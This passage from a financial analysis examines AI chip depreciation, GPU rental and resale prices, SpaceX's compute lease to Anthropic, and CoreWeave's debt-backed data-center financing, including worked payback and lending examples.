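If the chips stopped earning after three years, the company using six years would still have $50 billion of chips on its books and would have to write them off, cancelling most of the $70 billion of profit it had reported. Payback would still have taken two and a half years. If the chips stopped earning after two years, they would have brought in $80 billion and would never pay back their cost, whatever depreciation period the company used.

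The gap grows as companies buy more chips. If they bought $176 billion of chips in each of the three years from 2026, and charged a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase, a three-year life would add $176 billion of depreciation over the period compared with a six-year life. This matches Burry's figure, though he may have reached it differently. The five largest spenders' projected capex for 2026 is more than $800 billion. If half of that goes on chips and servers, and spending on them stays at that level for the next two years, the same calculation gives $400 billion. So if Burry is right about useful lives, his dollar figure is now probably too low.

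### What the companies use, and why

DSHR's Blog (2025) gives the dates on which the largest companies lengthened their servers' lives. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, adds Amazon's partial reversal.

| Company | Changes to server life through 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four to six years in 2022 |
| Alphabet | Four to six years in 2023 |
| Oracle | Five to six years in 2024 |
| Amazon | Five to six years in 2024, then back to five for some equipment in 2025 |
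| Meta | Five to five and a half years in January 2025 |

In September 2026, Cooper still described five or six years as the usual range, and CoreWeave uses six. Amazon said it cut assumed server lives because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, while Meta lengthened its servers' assumed lives in the same reporting season. Critics took the contrast as proof that managers pick whatever number suits them.

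Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to Wall Street analysts. According to The American Bazaar, Nvidia wrote that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that matches how long they use them, and that A100s, released in 2020, were still heavily used and valuable well past the two or three years critics expected. Burry replied that he stood by his analysis. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that A100s shipped six years earlier were running at full utilization, and she credited better software (*Stocktwits*). *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar argument about software in November 2026. CoreWeave argues that it can lease its chips again years later, according to Valens Research.

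Cooper argues that differences in useful life are not evidence of dishonesty, because accounting rules base useful life on how long each company plans to keep the equipment. A company that expects to sell a $100 server for $50 after three years records about $16.70 a year in depreciation, the same as a company that runs it for six years and then scraps it. Mistaken estimates also come to light eventually. Alongside its 2025 change in useful life, Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

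These arguments are reasonable, but the ones about the chips themselves come mostly from people who sell or rent chips. Failure records and market prices are better evidence.

### Why owners retire chips

Chips seldom wear out. The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta, which counted 220 interruptions from GPU or memory faults in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is about nine a year per hundred chips, but Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that most such faults need only a restart. He cites replacement records from Delta, a US research cluster, that imply annual replacement rates of 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, though the H100 rate is based on only two replacements. Used chips can be reliable too. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip older than the A100. After removing weak chips through stress tests, they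 ran 128 for a year and lost one.

Technical obsolescence is a bigger threat. A B300 can produce 24 times as many tokens as an H100 for about twice the hourly cost, as described in the last section. The older chip can still be worth running because its owner has already paid for it, so revenue only has to exceed running costs. Zeoli puts those costs at about $0.40 an hour for an A100, with five cents going to power and most of the rest to data center space.

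Scarce power changes this calculation, because an old chip may take up power that a new one could use. Suppose a building has enough power for either 1,000 old chips that each earn $0.90 an hour after running costs or 400 new ones that each earn $6. The old chips earn $900 an hour in total and the new ones $2,400. At $57,000 each, the new chips cost $22.8 million. If customers use 80% of the hours, the swap earns an extra $10.5 million a year and pays for itself in 2.2 years, even though the owner retires 1,000 working, profitable chips. If the owner had a second building with spare power, it would keep the old chips, and the new ones would pay for themselves in 1.4 years.

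A shortage of chips, by contrast, keeps older ones earning for longer, because customers who can't get the newest hardware rent what exists and owners have nothing to replace it with. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out".

Some cloud companies have kept chips much longer than six years. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's Azure scheduled its V100 machines for retirement in September 2025, about seven and a half years after the chip's launch, and had kept three older Nvidia models for seven to nine years. Cao and colleagues, however, put the typical deployment at about three years, in line with warranties. These accounts could both be right if operators replace some chips sooner than others, but Azure's dates show that chips can keep working for longer than three years.

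### Rents fell by four-fifths, then recovered

Rental prices indicate whether customers still want an old chip. The H100 has the fullest price record, with figures from Zeoli, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's blog and, for October 2026, the transaction data in the last section.

| Date | Short-term rent per H100-hour | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | more than $8.00 | – |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | – |
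| Early 2025 | $3.60 | – |
| October 2025 | about $2.00 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | – | $2.35 |
| June 2026 | $2.70 | – |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | – |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | – |

The short-term figures come from several indexes, so small differences between rows mean little. Burry published his accusation in November 2025, just after prices for one-year contracts hit their low. An H100 that cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would have taken five years to pay back at $1.70 an hour, with 70% of hours rented and running costs of $0.40.

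A month later, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* used the fall in rents to challenge Nvidia's account. For most customers, renting an old chip is equivalent to buying one second-hand, so the paper argued that H100 rents wouldn't have dropped by about 70% from their peak if demand for used chips were strong. This was a fair test, but it now points to stronger demand, because rents rose during 2026 even as newer chips arrived. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its range in July.

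Short-term H100 rents have only partly recovered, and in August they were still about two-thirds below their 2023 level. Intrator told investors that month that older chips rented "at or above where it was years ago". That can't be true of short-term H100 rents, but he may have meant CoreWeave's own contract prices, which had probably never been as high as the 2023 peak.

The A100, which has been on the market longer, launched on Amazon's cloud at $4.10 an hour in 2020 and rented for $1.02 to $1.58 by September 2026, according to Zeoli. Its price fell about 18% a year. After running costs of $0.40 an hour, a six-year-old A100 still earned $0.62 to $1.18. The newer B200 rented for roughly $5.30 to $7.05 an hour, according to Nvidia's post.

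Renewals also suggest that older chips remain in demand. In November 2025, Wallstreetcn's *CoreWeave Earnings Call* (2025) reported firm prices for CoreWeave's older GPUs. Zeoli writes that CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. A long renewal shows that the customer expects the chip to stay useful, but how much it adds to the owner's return depends on the rent. At the market rates above, an A100 rented 70% of the time would earn only about $3,800 to $7,200 a year.

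### Most of the money comes early

Zeoli used the market rents to reconstruct what an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 has earned. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, so it recovered its purchase price in about 1.4 years. If it earns $12,000 in each of the next three years, its six-year total will be about $101,000, half of it from the first two years.

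A six-year life fits this chip well, but straight-line depreciation, the usual way of spreading the cost, doesn't. It charges the same $6,667 every year, which is 21% of the cash in year 1 and 56% in year 6. Reported profit drops from $25,800 to $5,300, though the chip works as well as ever. Sum-of-years-digits, another standard method, charges more at the start. The numbers from 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the price in the first year ($11,400) and 1/21 in the last ($1,900).

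This matters most for a fast-growing company. If its fleet grows by 50% a year and it keeps chips for six years, 61% of them are two years old or younger and in their best earning years. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation then equals 31% of the fleet's cash after running costs. If the fleet stops growing, the share rises to 40%, which lowers the profit margin by nine points even if no chip fails and no company changes its policy.

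### What buyers pay for used chips

Resale prices suggest that a six-year depreciation schedule was about right for the A100. Cao and colleagues found that the 40-gigabyte version, which launched at $12,000 in May 2020, sold second-hand for $1,900 in March 2026. By then, a chip bought at launch would have had a book value of about $300 on a six-year straight-line schedule. On a three-year schedule, its book value would have reached zero in 2023.

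The V100, which launched at $10,000 in May 2018, lost more. The researchers bought theirs in two batches in 2024, at $215 each in May and $170 in July, and by March 2026 the price had fallen to $60. An owner who had counted on a good resale price after six years would have been disappointed, but one who had depreciated the chips to zero over six years would have had nothing left to write off.

The price of a used H100 falls between the two sides' estimates of its remaining value. A new H100 cost about $32,000 in 2024, and a used one cost $18,500 in March 2026, or 58% of the new price. After two years, a six-year depreciation schedule leaves 67% of the purchase price on the books, and a three-year schedule leaves 33%.

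By October 2026, B200s were reselling for 158% of their original price, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), which cites the data firm Silicon Data. The same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a GPU lasts eight years or more. The resale price is poor evidence for his claim, because a buyer who pays more than the original price for a used chip probably can't get a new one soon enough. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that shortages and gluts move prices sharply.

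### What a V100 can still do

Cao and colleagues built their V100 cluster entirely from second-hand parts. It cost $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. V100s have little memory and slow links between chips, so they wrote software that places different layers of a model on different chips and passes along only each layer's result.

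The comparison was between 128 V100s and one B200 on an 8-billion-parameter model, and between the same V100s and eight B200s on a 70-billion-parameter model. The electricity costs assume US prices.

| Model and type of work | V100 tokens per second | B200 tokens per second | V100 electricity per million tokens | B200 electricity per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, long prompts | 223,936 | 62,651 | $0.0014 | $0.0004 |
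| 8 billion, long answers | 8,128 | 26,037 | $0.04 | $0.0009 |
| 70 billion, long prompts | 1,512 | 37,045 | $0.20 | $0.01 |
| 70 billion, long answers | 2,536 | 24,695 | $0.12 | $0.01 |

Together AI, one company that serves these models, charged $0.10 per million tokens for the smaller model and $0.88 for the larger. At those prices, the study's figures suggest the V100s could still cover their electricity costs in every case listed.

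The figures for the larger model are probably too favorable. At the study's US price of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, an electricity cost of $0.20 per million tokens implies that each V100 draws about 70 watts, but Nvidia rates the chip at up to 300. At full power, electricity would cost about $0.85 per million tokens with long prompts, which leaves almost nothing for space, repairs or staff. The V100 still looks useful for small models where power is cheap and plentiful. An operator short of power would do far better with new chips, since even by the study's numbers, B200s produce about 40 times as many tokens per kilowatt on the larger model.

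### Which side the evidence favors

So far the evidence favors the companies on how long a chip lasts. A general three-year limit doesn't fit the A100's rental or resale prices, and H100s have entered their fourth year earning well above their running costs. Burry has a stronger case about timing, because straight-line depreciation makes a young, growing fleet look more profitable than it will when growth slows. Neither point settles whether the spending was worthwhile, because, as Rajgopal argues, a company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less on it than it cost to raise the money.

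The A100 is also only one generation, and its later years fell in a boom. A fall in demand would lower rents and leave more hours unsold for every generation at once. Under US rules, a company must write equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and selling it falls below its book value. Zeoli's H100 had $20,000 left on the books after three years. If 70% of its hours are rented and it has no resale value, its rent must average about $1.50 an hour over the next three years to avoid a write-down. One-year contracts were only 20 cents above that in October 2025. A write-down would support Burry's view of the accounts, but this owner recovered the purchase price long ago.

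Buyers in late 2026 don't have that cushion. The B300 server in the last section pays back in 1.3 years only if its rent stays at $6.89 per chip-hour. If the rent fell to $2 after six months and customers still rented 80% of the hours, payback would take 4.8 years.

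## SpaceX's lease to Anthropic and the claim of one-month payback

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, along with two large data centers in Memphis called Colossus and Colossus II. PitchBook, a private-company data firm, compared the rent with a construction cost that SpaceX had deleted from a draft filing and concluded that SpaceX would recover its spending in under a month. The construction cost almost certainly leaves out the chips. Including them, payback takes about 12 to 20 months, provided someone keeps paying the same rent.

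### The contract

SpaceX disclosed the terms in its IPO filings. According to the *S-1/A*, an amended filing from early June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total, but SpaceX could count on only about six months of rent, or at most $7.5 billion. The original filing of May 20, which Willison (2026) quotes, did not include the three-month minimum.

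Anthropic leased all of Colossus, which it described as having more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists the chips as H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, and reports that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly for inference. The other 105,000 or so leased chips are in Colossus II. SpaceX's figures for that site imply about 2 kilowatts per chip, so these chips need roughly 200 megawatts and the whole lease needs about 500 megawatts. *SpaceX*, by the newsletter writer robonomics, estimates 590 megawatts for the lease from public data on each type of chip. On these two estimates, the rent is $25–30 million per megawatt per year.

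The two companies soon enlarged the deal. In September, Reuters reported a maximum value of $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic reported a higher figure in its October filing. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that figure with the June terms.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, expected from December |
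| Maximum total | $43.75–46.25 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms are the ones to test, because SpaceX published both the rent and the number of chips.

### What the deleted figure covers

The first draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted confidentially on March 30, reported "data center construction costs of $2.7 million per megawatt" and compared this with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. The $2.7 million figure applied to the first two clusters, or groups of linked chips, at Colossus II, which SpaceX then called Macrohard. The second draft, dated May 7, replaced both numbers with the phrase "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

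Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports PitchBook's result without showing the calculation. PitchBook probably added the two clusters' power use, 210 and 220 megawatts, and multiplied the total by $2.7 million per megawatt. That gives a cost of $1.16 billion, or 0.93 months of Anthropic's rent.

The same $1.16 billion comes to about $5,300 for each of the 220,000 chips in those clusters. One cluster uses GB200s and the other GB300s. A server with the closely related B300 costs $57,000 per chip, so the $2.7 million can't include hardware at anything close to that price. SpaceX's benchmark also looks like the price of a building without computers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the building and power infrastructure alone cost $13 million per megawatt. The $2.7 million may also exclude some power equipment, since SpaceX lists power infrastructure as a separate cost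 elsewhere in the draft.

SpaceX's accounts support this reading. Its AI business spent $12.7 billion on capex in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The two sites together provide about one gigawatt, which would have cost only $2.7 billion at the deleted figure.

The cost and the rent also cover different sites. The deleted cost figure is for Colossus II alone, but about two-thirds of the chips Anthropic rents are in Colossus. Anthropic rents only part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its own next model, Grok 5. Colossus may have been cheap to build too, because xAI reused the shell of an old factory, but the deleted figure doesn't include its cost.

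PitchBook appears to have used the full rent without subtracting electricity, staff and repairs, but this matters much less. At the running cost used earlier, about $1 billion per gigawatt per year, the leased capacity would cost $0.5–0.6 billion a year to run, or about 4% of the rent. SpaceX generates some of its own power on site, which may cost more, but even doubling the running cost would make little difference.

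PitchBook's second result doesn't agree with its first. Doubling the cost should double the payback period from 0.93 months to 1.86, but PitchBook gives 2.2 months. Rent for 2.2 months is $2.75 billion. One gigawatt at the original $2.7 million per megawatt would cost nearly the same, as would about 510 megawatts at double that rate. PitchBook may have used different capacities for the two results.

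The table corrects the calculation one step at a time.

| Calculation | Outlay | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| 430 megawatts at the deleted construction cost | $1.2 billion | 0.9 months |
| The leased 500–590 megawatts at the same cost | $1.4–1.6 billion | 1.1–1.3 months |
| After subtracting running costs | $1.4–1.6 billion | 1.1–1.3 months |
| With chips and all other equipment included | $14.5–24.2 billion | 12–20 months |

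### The full cost of a gigawatt

The last row assumes an all-in cost of $29–41 billion per gigawatt. The upper figure is Van Nieuwerburgh's, for a typical new campus. The lower figure is the investment firm ARK's estimate of SpaceX's own spending, as cited by robonomics. Foxconn's $47 billion figure is for the newer and more expensive Vera Rubin systems.

Component prices provide a check on ARK's estimate. Robonomics assumes that the lease covers 200,000 H100s and H200s and 125,000 GB200s and GB300s. At $40,000 for each older chip, including its share of the server and network, and $57,000 for each newer one, the hardware costs $15.1 billion. Construction adds $1.6 billion at SpaceX's deleted figure, or $7.3 billion at the industry benchmark. The total is $16.7–22.4 billion for 590 megawatts, or $28–38 billion per gigawatt.

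The bottom of that range is close to ARK's figure, so $29 billion is plausible if SpaceX built as cheaply as it stated in the draft. That figure is probably still somewhat low, because the price of the newer chips doesn't include the network between servers. SpaceX's reported AI capex, about $20 billion for roughly one gigawatt, is a weaker check because it leaves out whatever xAI spent before 2025 and may include equipment for later expansions.

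These payback periods are also counted from when Anthropic began paying. xAI opened Colossus in 2024, so for the oldest H100s, counting from the purchase date makes payback well over a year longer. xAI used those chips for its own models in the meantime, but they brought in no rent.

### Why the rent is so high

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt must earn $8.5 billion a year to cover its costs. Anthropic agreed to pay roughly three times that amount, and about double Epoch's higher estimate, which assumes the equipment lasts only three years.

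SpaceX seems to have charged Anthropic about the going rate. The rent works out to $5.27 per chip-hour. In June 2026, H100s rented for about $2.70 an hour, and robonomics found on-demand prices of roughly $9 to $10.50 for GB200s. For the assumed mix of chips, those prices average $5.10 to $5.70. Surprisingly, Anthropic got almost no discount for renting 325,000 chips at once.

In June, Google agreed to pay more, renting about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. If these are the GB200s and GB300s that fill most of Colossus II, they use about 220 megawatts and would cost $9 billion at $41 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX would recover that in about ten months. At Google's price per chip, the extra $1.85 billion a month in Anthropic's enlarged contract would rent about 221,000 chips. SpaceX planned to add at least 220,000 in the next phase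 of Colossus II, so Anthropic may have rented the whole expansion.

Other customers followed. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that Reflection AI, a developer of open models, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. In September, SpaceX's finance chief announced another deal, with a customer he didn't name, worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

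SpaceX could charge these prices because it had working chips when few others did. It brought the first cluster at Colossus II online in 91 days and the second in 64, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data center. At $25 million per megawatt per year, 21 extra months of rent on the first cluster would come to $9.2 billion. That is more than the $8.6 billion the cluster would cost at $41 billion per gigawatt, and several times the $2 billion that SpaceX's cheap construction would have saved. A slower builder could buy its chips later, so the advantage of speed is smaller than $9.2 billion. But if rents fell before it finished, the slower builder might never earn rents this high.

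SpaceX's own difficulties also contributed to the lease. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that connection delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link Colossus with the company's other data centers. SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Because SpaceX had already bought the chips, leasing them could make sense regardless of the payback period on the original purchase.

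### What happens when the tenant can leave

The payback period depends most on how long the high rent lasts. Losing Anthropic after six months could add years to it, while the difference between $29 billion and $41 billion per gigawatt changes it by a few months.

If Anthropic had left at the first opportunity under the June terms, SpaceX would have collected at most $7.5 billion, or about $7.2 billion after running costs, which is 30% to 50% of the outlay. If new tenants then paid $9 million per megawatt per year, the average Tunguz calculated for CoreWeave's whole fleet, payback would take 2.3 to 4.1 years in total. If half the capacity also stayed empty, it would take 4.6 to 8.7 years. Many of the chips might not last that long, since about 60% are H100s and H200s that were already well into their working lives.

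SpaceX chose this risk. Musk wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and the company told the SEC that the shortage would let it easily move the capacity to other customers. A short contract lets SpaceX raise the rent or take the chips back for Grok. The choice has worked well so far. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter.

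The October terms also give SpaceX more protection, because neither company can now leave before early April 2027. Nine months at the original rent, from July 2026 through March 2027, would earn SpaceX about $10.8 billion after running costs, or 45% to 75% of what the original capacity cost. To recover the rest, SpaceX would need Anthropic to stay or new tenants to replace it.

The notice period is a risk for Anthropic too, because SpaceX could end the lease before the long-term capacity meant to replace it is ready (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic was already spending $5.0 billion a quarter on short-term computing, and it might have to pay even more elsewhere if the shortage continued.

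If the shortage ended, SpaceX would be the more exposed of the two. It could replace one departing customer fairly easily while others were waiting for chips, but a general fall in demand would give all its customers a reason to leave or ask for lower rents at once. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX said its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either side leave on 90 days' notice.

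## Capacity built with borrowed money: CoreWeave and the Broadcom lease

SpaceX already owned the chips it rented to Anthropic, so it could accept a contract that either side may end on 90 days' notice. CoreWeave has much less room to accept such terms. It expects to spend $37–39 billion on capex in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Most of that money has to come from outside the company, and lenders provide it largely because customers have signed contracts they can't easily leave.

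### How a contract becomes a loan

The customer signs a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to pay for a fixed amount of capacity over several years whether or not it uses that capacity. The cloud company typically puts the contract and the chips into a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, and a lender advances most of the chips' price to that entity, often in stages as equipment arrives. Once the chips are running, the customer's payments first cover electricity and other operating costs, then interest, then repayments on the loan. Whatever remains belongs to the cloud company's shareholders.

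If the customer stops paying, the lender can take the chips and rent or sell them at the going rate for used chips. But it would much rather collect the rent, so it carefully checks whether the customer can pay. A promise from Meta, which earns billions from advertising, is worth more than the same promise from a startup that still needs investors' money to pay its bills. The lender also wants the rent to repay the loan before the contract ends, so that repayment doesn't depend on what the chips are worth afterwards.

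A good contract makes borrowing much cheaper. Dina reports that CoreWeave is planning a loan tied to customer contracts and expects it to get an investment-grade rating. Early talks suggest a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half of what its junk bonds pay. On $10 billion, the difference comes to more than $700 million a year. Holders of unsecured bonds have no claim on particular chips or contracts, so they depend on what is left after secured lenders are paid. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded more than 16%. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that at such yields the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027.

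Most of CoreWeave's debt is recourse debt, meaning that lenders can pursue the company itself as well as the chips and contract behind a loan. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) puts the company's total debt at $46.9 billion at the end of September, of which $41.6 billion is recourse. One failed contract could therefore hurt the whole business, whereas in the purest form of contract-backed lending, the lender can claim only the chips and contract of the entity that borrowed.

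Customers have also become lenders, in effect, by paying CoreWeave in advance. The company expects about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results, including more than $3 billion for infrastructure that is already running. Prepayments carry no stated interest, though customers may get a lower price in return. CoreWeave repays the money by providing computing, so the chips serving those customers will bring in less cash later.

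### What CoreWeave's payback period left out

When CoreWeave went public in March 2025, it estimated in its prospectus an average cash payback period of about 2.5 years on its signed contracts, including customers' prepayments. Counting prepayments shortens the period, because that cash arrives before CoreWeave has provided the service. The estimate also excludes interest, which now equals 23% of CoreWeave's revenue.

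The table compares three years of third-quarter results. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CoreWeave's own earnings release.

| Third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $584 million | $1,365 million | $3,661 million |
| Operating income | $117 million | $52 million | $207 million |
| Operating margin | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Net interest | $104 million | $311 million | $846 million |
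| Interest as a share of revenue | 18% | 23% | 23% |

In 2024, CoreWeave's operating income just covered its interest. Two years later, revenue was six times as high, but interest was four times operating income. Some of this is due to timing, since a company that builds this fast pays interest on chips that aren't yet producing revenue. At the end of September, CoreWeave's debt equaled about five years of adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at the third-quarter pace. Much of that debt had presumably paid for equipment that contributed little or nothing to the quarter's earnings.

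The gap should narrow soon. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay, was $467 million short of the interest bill in the third quarter, and CoreWeave's forecasts imply a shortfall of $200–400 million in the fourth. Higher prices explain a good part of the improvement. Management said it raised prices by another 10% after July's 25% increase, and that older A100 and H100 chips were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. The company raised its revenue forecast for the year but not its forecast for the power it will have running by December. Global Data Center Hub calls part of the quarter "scarcity pricing", which seems right. If so, some of the new margin will disappear when chips become easier to get.

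CoreWeave generated $1.98 billion in operating cash flow in the quarter and paid $9.44 billion for equipment. Free cash flow was therefore −$7.5 billion, after −$4.7 billion in the first quarter and −$5.7 billion in the second. Reported capex was higher, at $14.5 billion, probably because it includes equipment that CoreWeave had received but not yet paid for.

Customers' advance payments added $2.13 billion to operating cash flow, more than the total. But customers also owed CoreWeave $1.74 billion more at the end of the quarter than at the start, which reduced operating cash flow. Without either item, the business would still have generated about $1.6 billion, enough to pay for only a sixth of the equipment.

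### A backlog that needs more borrowing

CoreWeave's backlog is the revenue customers have signed for but CoreWeave hasn't yet earned. It reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $55.6 billion a year earlier. At the third-quarter pace, that is nine years of revenue. Gerut reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (2026) that the backlog was $104.2 billion in June.

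The backlog is good evidence of demand, but it turns into cash only after CoreWeave has built the capacity. The company has contracted for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power, of which about 1.7 gigawatts are running. In the third quarter it added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of running capacity. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $28 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment alone, equipping the other 2.9 gigawatts would cost about $81 billion. A growing backlog therefore means several years of additional borrowing before CoreWeave can start to borrow less.

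CoreWeave also depends on a few large customers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that its largest customer accounted for 30% of third-quarter revenue, compared with 33% at Nebius, a rival. CoreWeave's revenue from that customer was about $1.1 billion, more than its interest for the quarter. CoreWeave told analysts that the largest single-customer share of its backlog fell from about 85% at the start of 2025 to no more than about 35% by that autumn.

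### One contract, on time and late

A hypothetical example shows how shareholders can lose money on hardware that pays back quickly. The equipment costs 100, and a four-year take-or-pay contract leaves 40 a year after running costs. Payback takes 2.5 years, the same as the average in CoreWeave's prospectus. The owner borrows 80 at 10% interest, and its shareholders put in the other 20. All the cash goes to the lender until the owner has repaid the loan. The equipment is worth nothing when the contract ends.

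If the chips start on time, the owner repays the loan during the third year. Shareholders invest 20 and receive 65.9 in total, a profit of 45.9.

Now suppose the data center opens a year late and the contract still ends on its original date.

| Year | Loan at start | Interest | Cash from the contract | Loan at end | Cash to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 88.0 | 0 |
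| 2 | 88.0 | 8.8 | 40 | 56.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 56.8 | 5.7 | 40 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 2.2 | 40 | 0 | 15.3 |

The shareholders put in 20 and get back 15.3, even though the customer never missed a payment and the equipment paid back within 2.5 years of being switched on. The equipment earned 120 on an outlay of 100, but interest came to 24.7.

The next table gives the shareholders' profit or loss at different interest rates. The 7.5% rate is close to what CoreWeave expects to pay on its new contract-backed loan, and 14% is close to the yield on its junk bonds.

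| | No interest | 7.5% | 10% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 60.0 | 49.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 |
| A year late, customer still takes four full years | 60.0 | 42.4 | 35.3 | 22.5 |
| A year late, contract ends on its original date | 20.0 | 2.4 | −4.7 | −17.5 |

Neither the interest nor the delay alone causes a loss. The contract's end date matters more than the interest rate. At 10% interest, a year's delay costs shareholders about 11 if the customer still takes its full four years, and about 51 if the customer does not.

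CoreWeave experienced a milder version of this in 2025. A data center developer fell behind schedule, and CoreWeave cut its revenue and capex forecasts for the year, but the customer contract kept its full value (Fortune, 2025). The same delay could have cost CoreWeave much more if the customer had been less patient or had found cheaper chips in the meantime.

Rent on the building can add to the loss. Tunguz notes that CoreWeave leases space from the data center owner Core Scientific on 12-year take-or-pay terms, at $100–115 per kilowatt per month. On the scale of the invented contract, that is 4 or 5 a year. If the chip owner had to pay this rent while the chips sat idle, the profit of 2.4 at 7.5% interest would become a loss. When a five-year customer contract ends, CoreWeave also still owes seven years of rent, or about $8–10 million per megawatt. That is roughly one year of revenue per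 megawatt at its current average price, which is manageable as long as new customers keep arriving.

However, the example's assumption that the chips are worthless after four years is pessimistic. A100s still sold for 16% of their launch price after almost six years. Selling the chips at that percentage of their launch price would more than cover the loss at 10% interest and nearly cover the loss at 14%.

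### The $63 billion lease

On October 26, 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will use. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* describes it as one of the largest debt deals of the AI buildout. A new special purpose vehicle will buy accelerators and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

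The vehicle has two layers of debt. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the chips and the rent, and second-lien lenders collect only after them. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, and Blackstone is the sole provider of the committed portion of the second-lien debt. The announcement mentions no shareholders' money beneath the debt to absorb losses, as there was in the invented contract, though Broadcom's own promise gives lenders some of the same protection.

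Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the deal if Anthropic defaults. The press release describes a narrower commitment called "residual value support", a promise about what the chips will be worth that covers only an amount equal to the first-lien part of the debt. The second-lien lenders appear to have no such protection.

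Suppose the first-lien loan is $50 billion and the second-lien loan is $13 billion, though the real split may be quite different, and Anthropic defaults before repaying anything. If the chips sell for $30 billion, Broadcom pays the first-lien lenders the remaining $20 billion, and the second-lien lenders lose all $13 billion. If the chips sell for $55 billion, the first-lien lenders are fully repaid from the sale, the second-lien lenders lose $8 billion, and Broadcom pays nothing.

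| What goes wrong | Who loses money |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has too little use for the chips, or better ones appear, but it keeps paying | Anthropic |
| Anthropic defaults and the chips fetch more than the first-lien loan but less than the whole debt | Second-lien lenders, including Blackstone |
| Anthropic defaults and the chips fetch less than the first-lien loan | Broadcom and the second-lien lenders |
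| Anthropic defaults, the chips fetch too little and Broadcom can't pay | All the lenders |

It is harder to say who pays for a delay. If Anthropic owes rent only once the chips are running, the lenders have to wait for their money. If it owes rent from delivery, it could be paying for chips that sit in a warehouse until a building has power.

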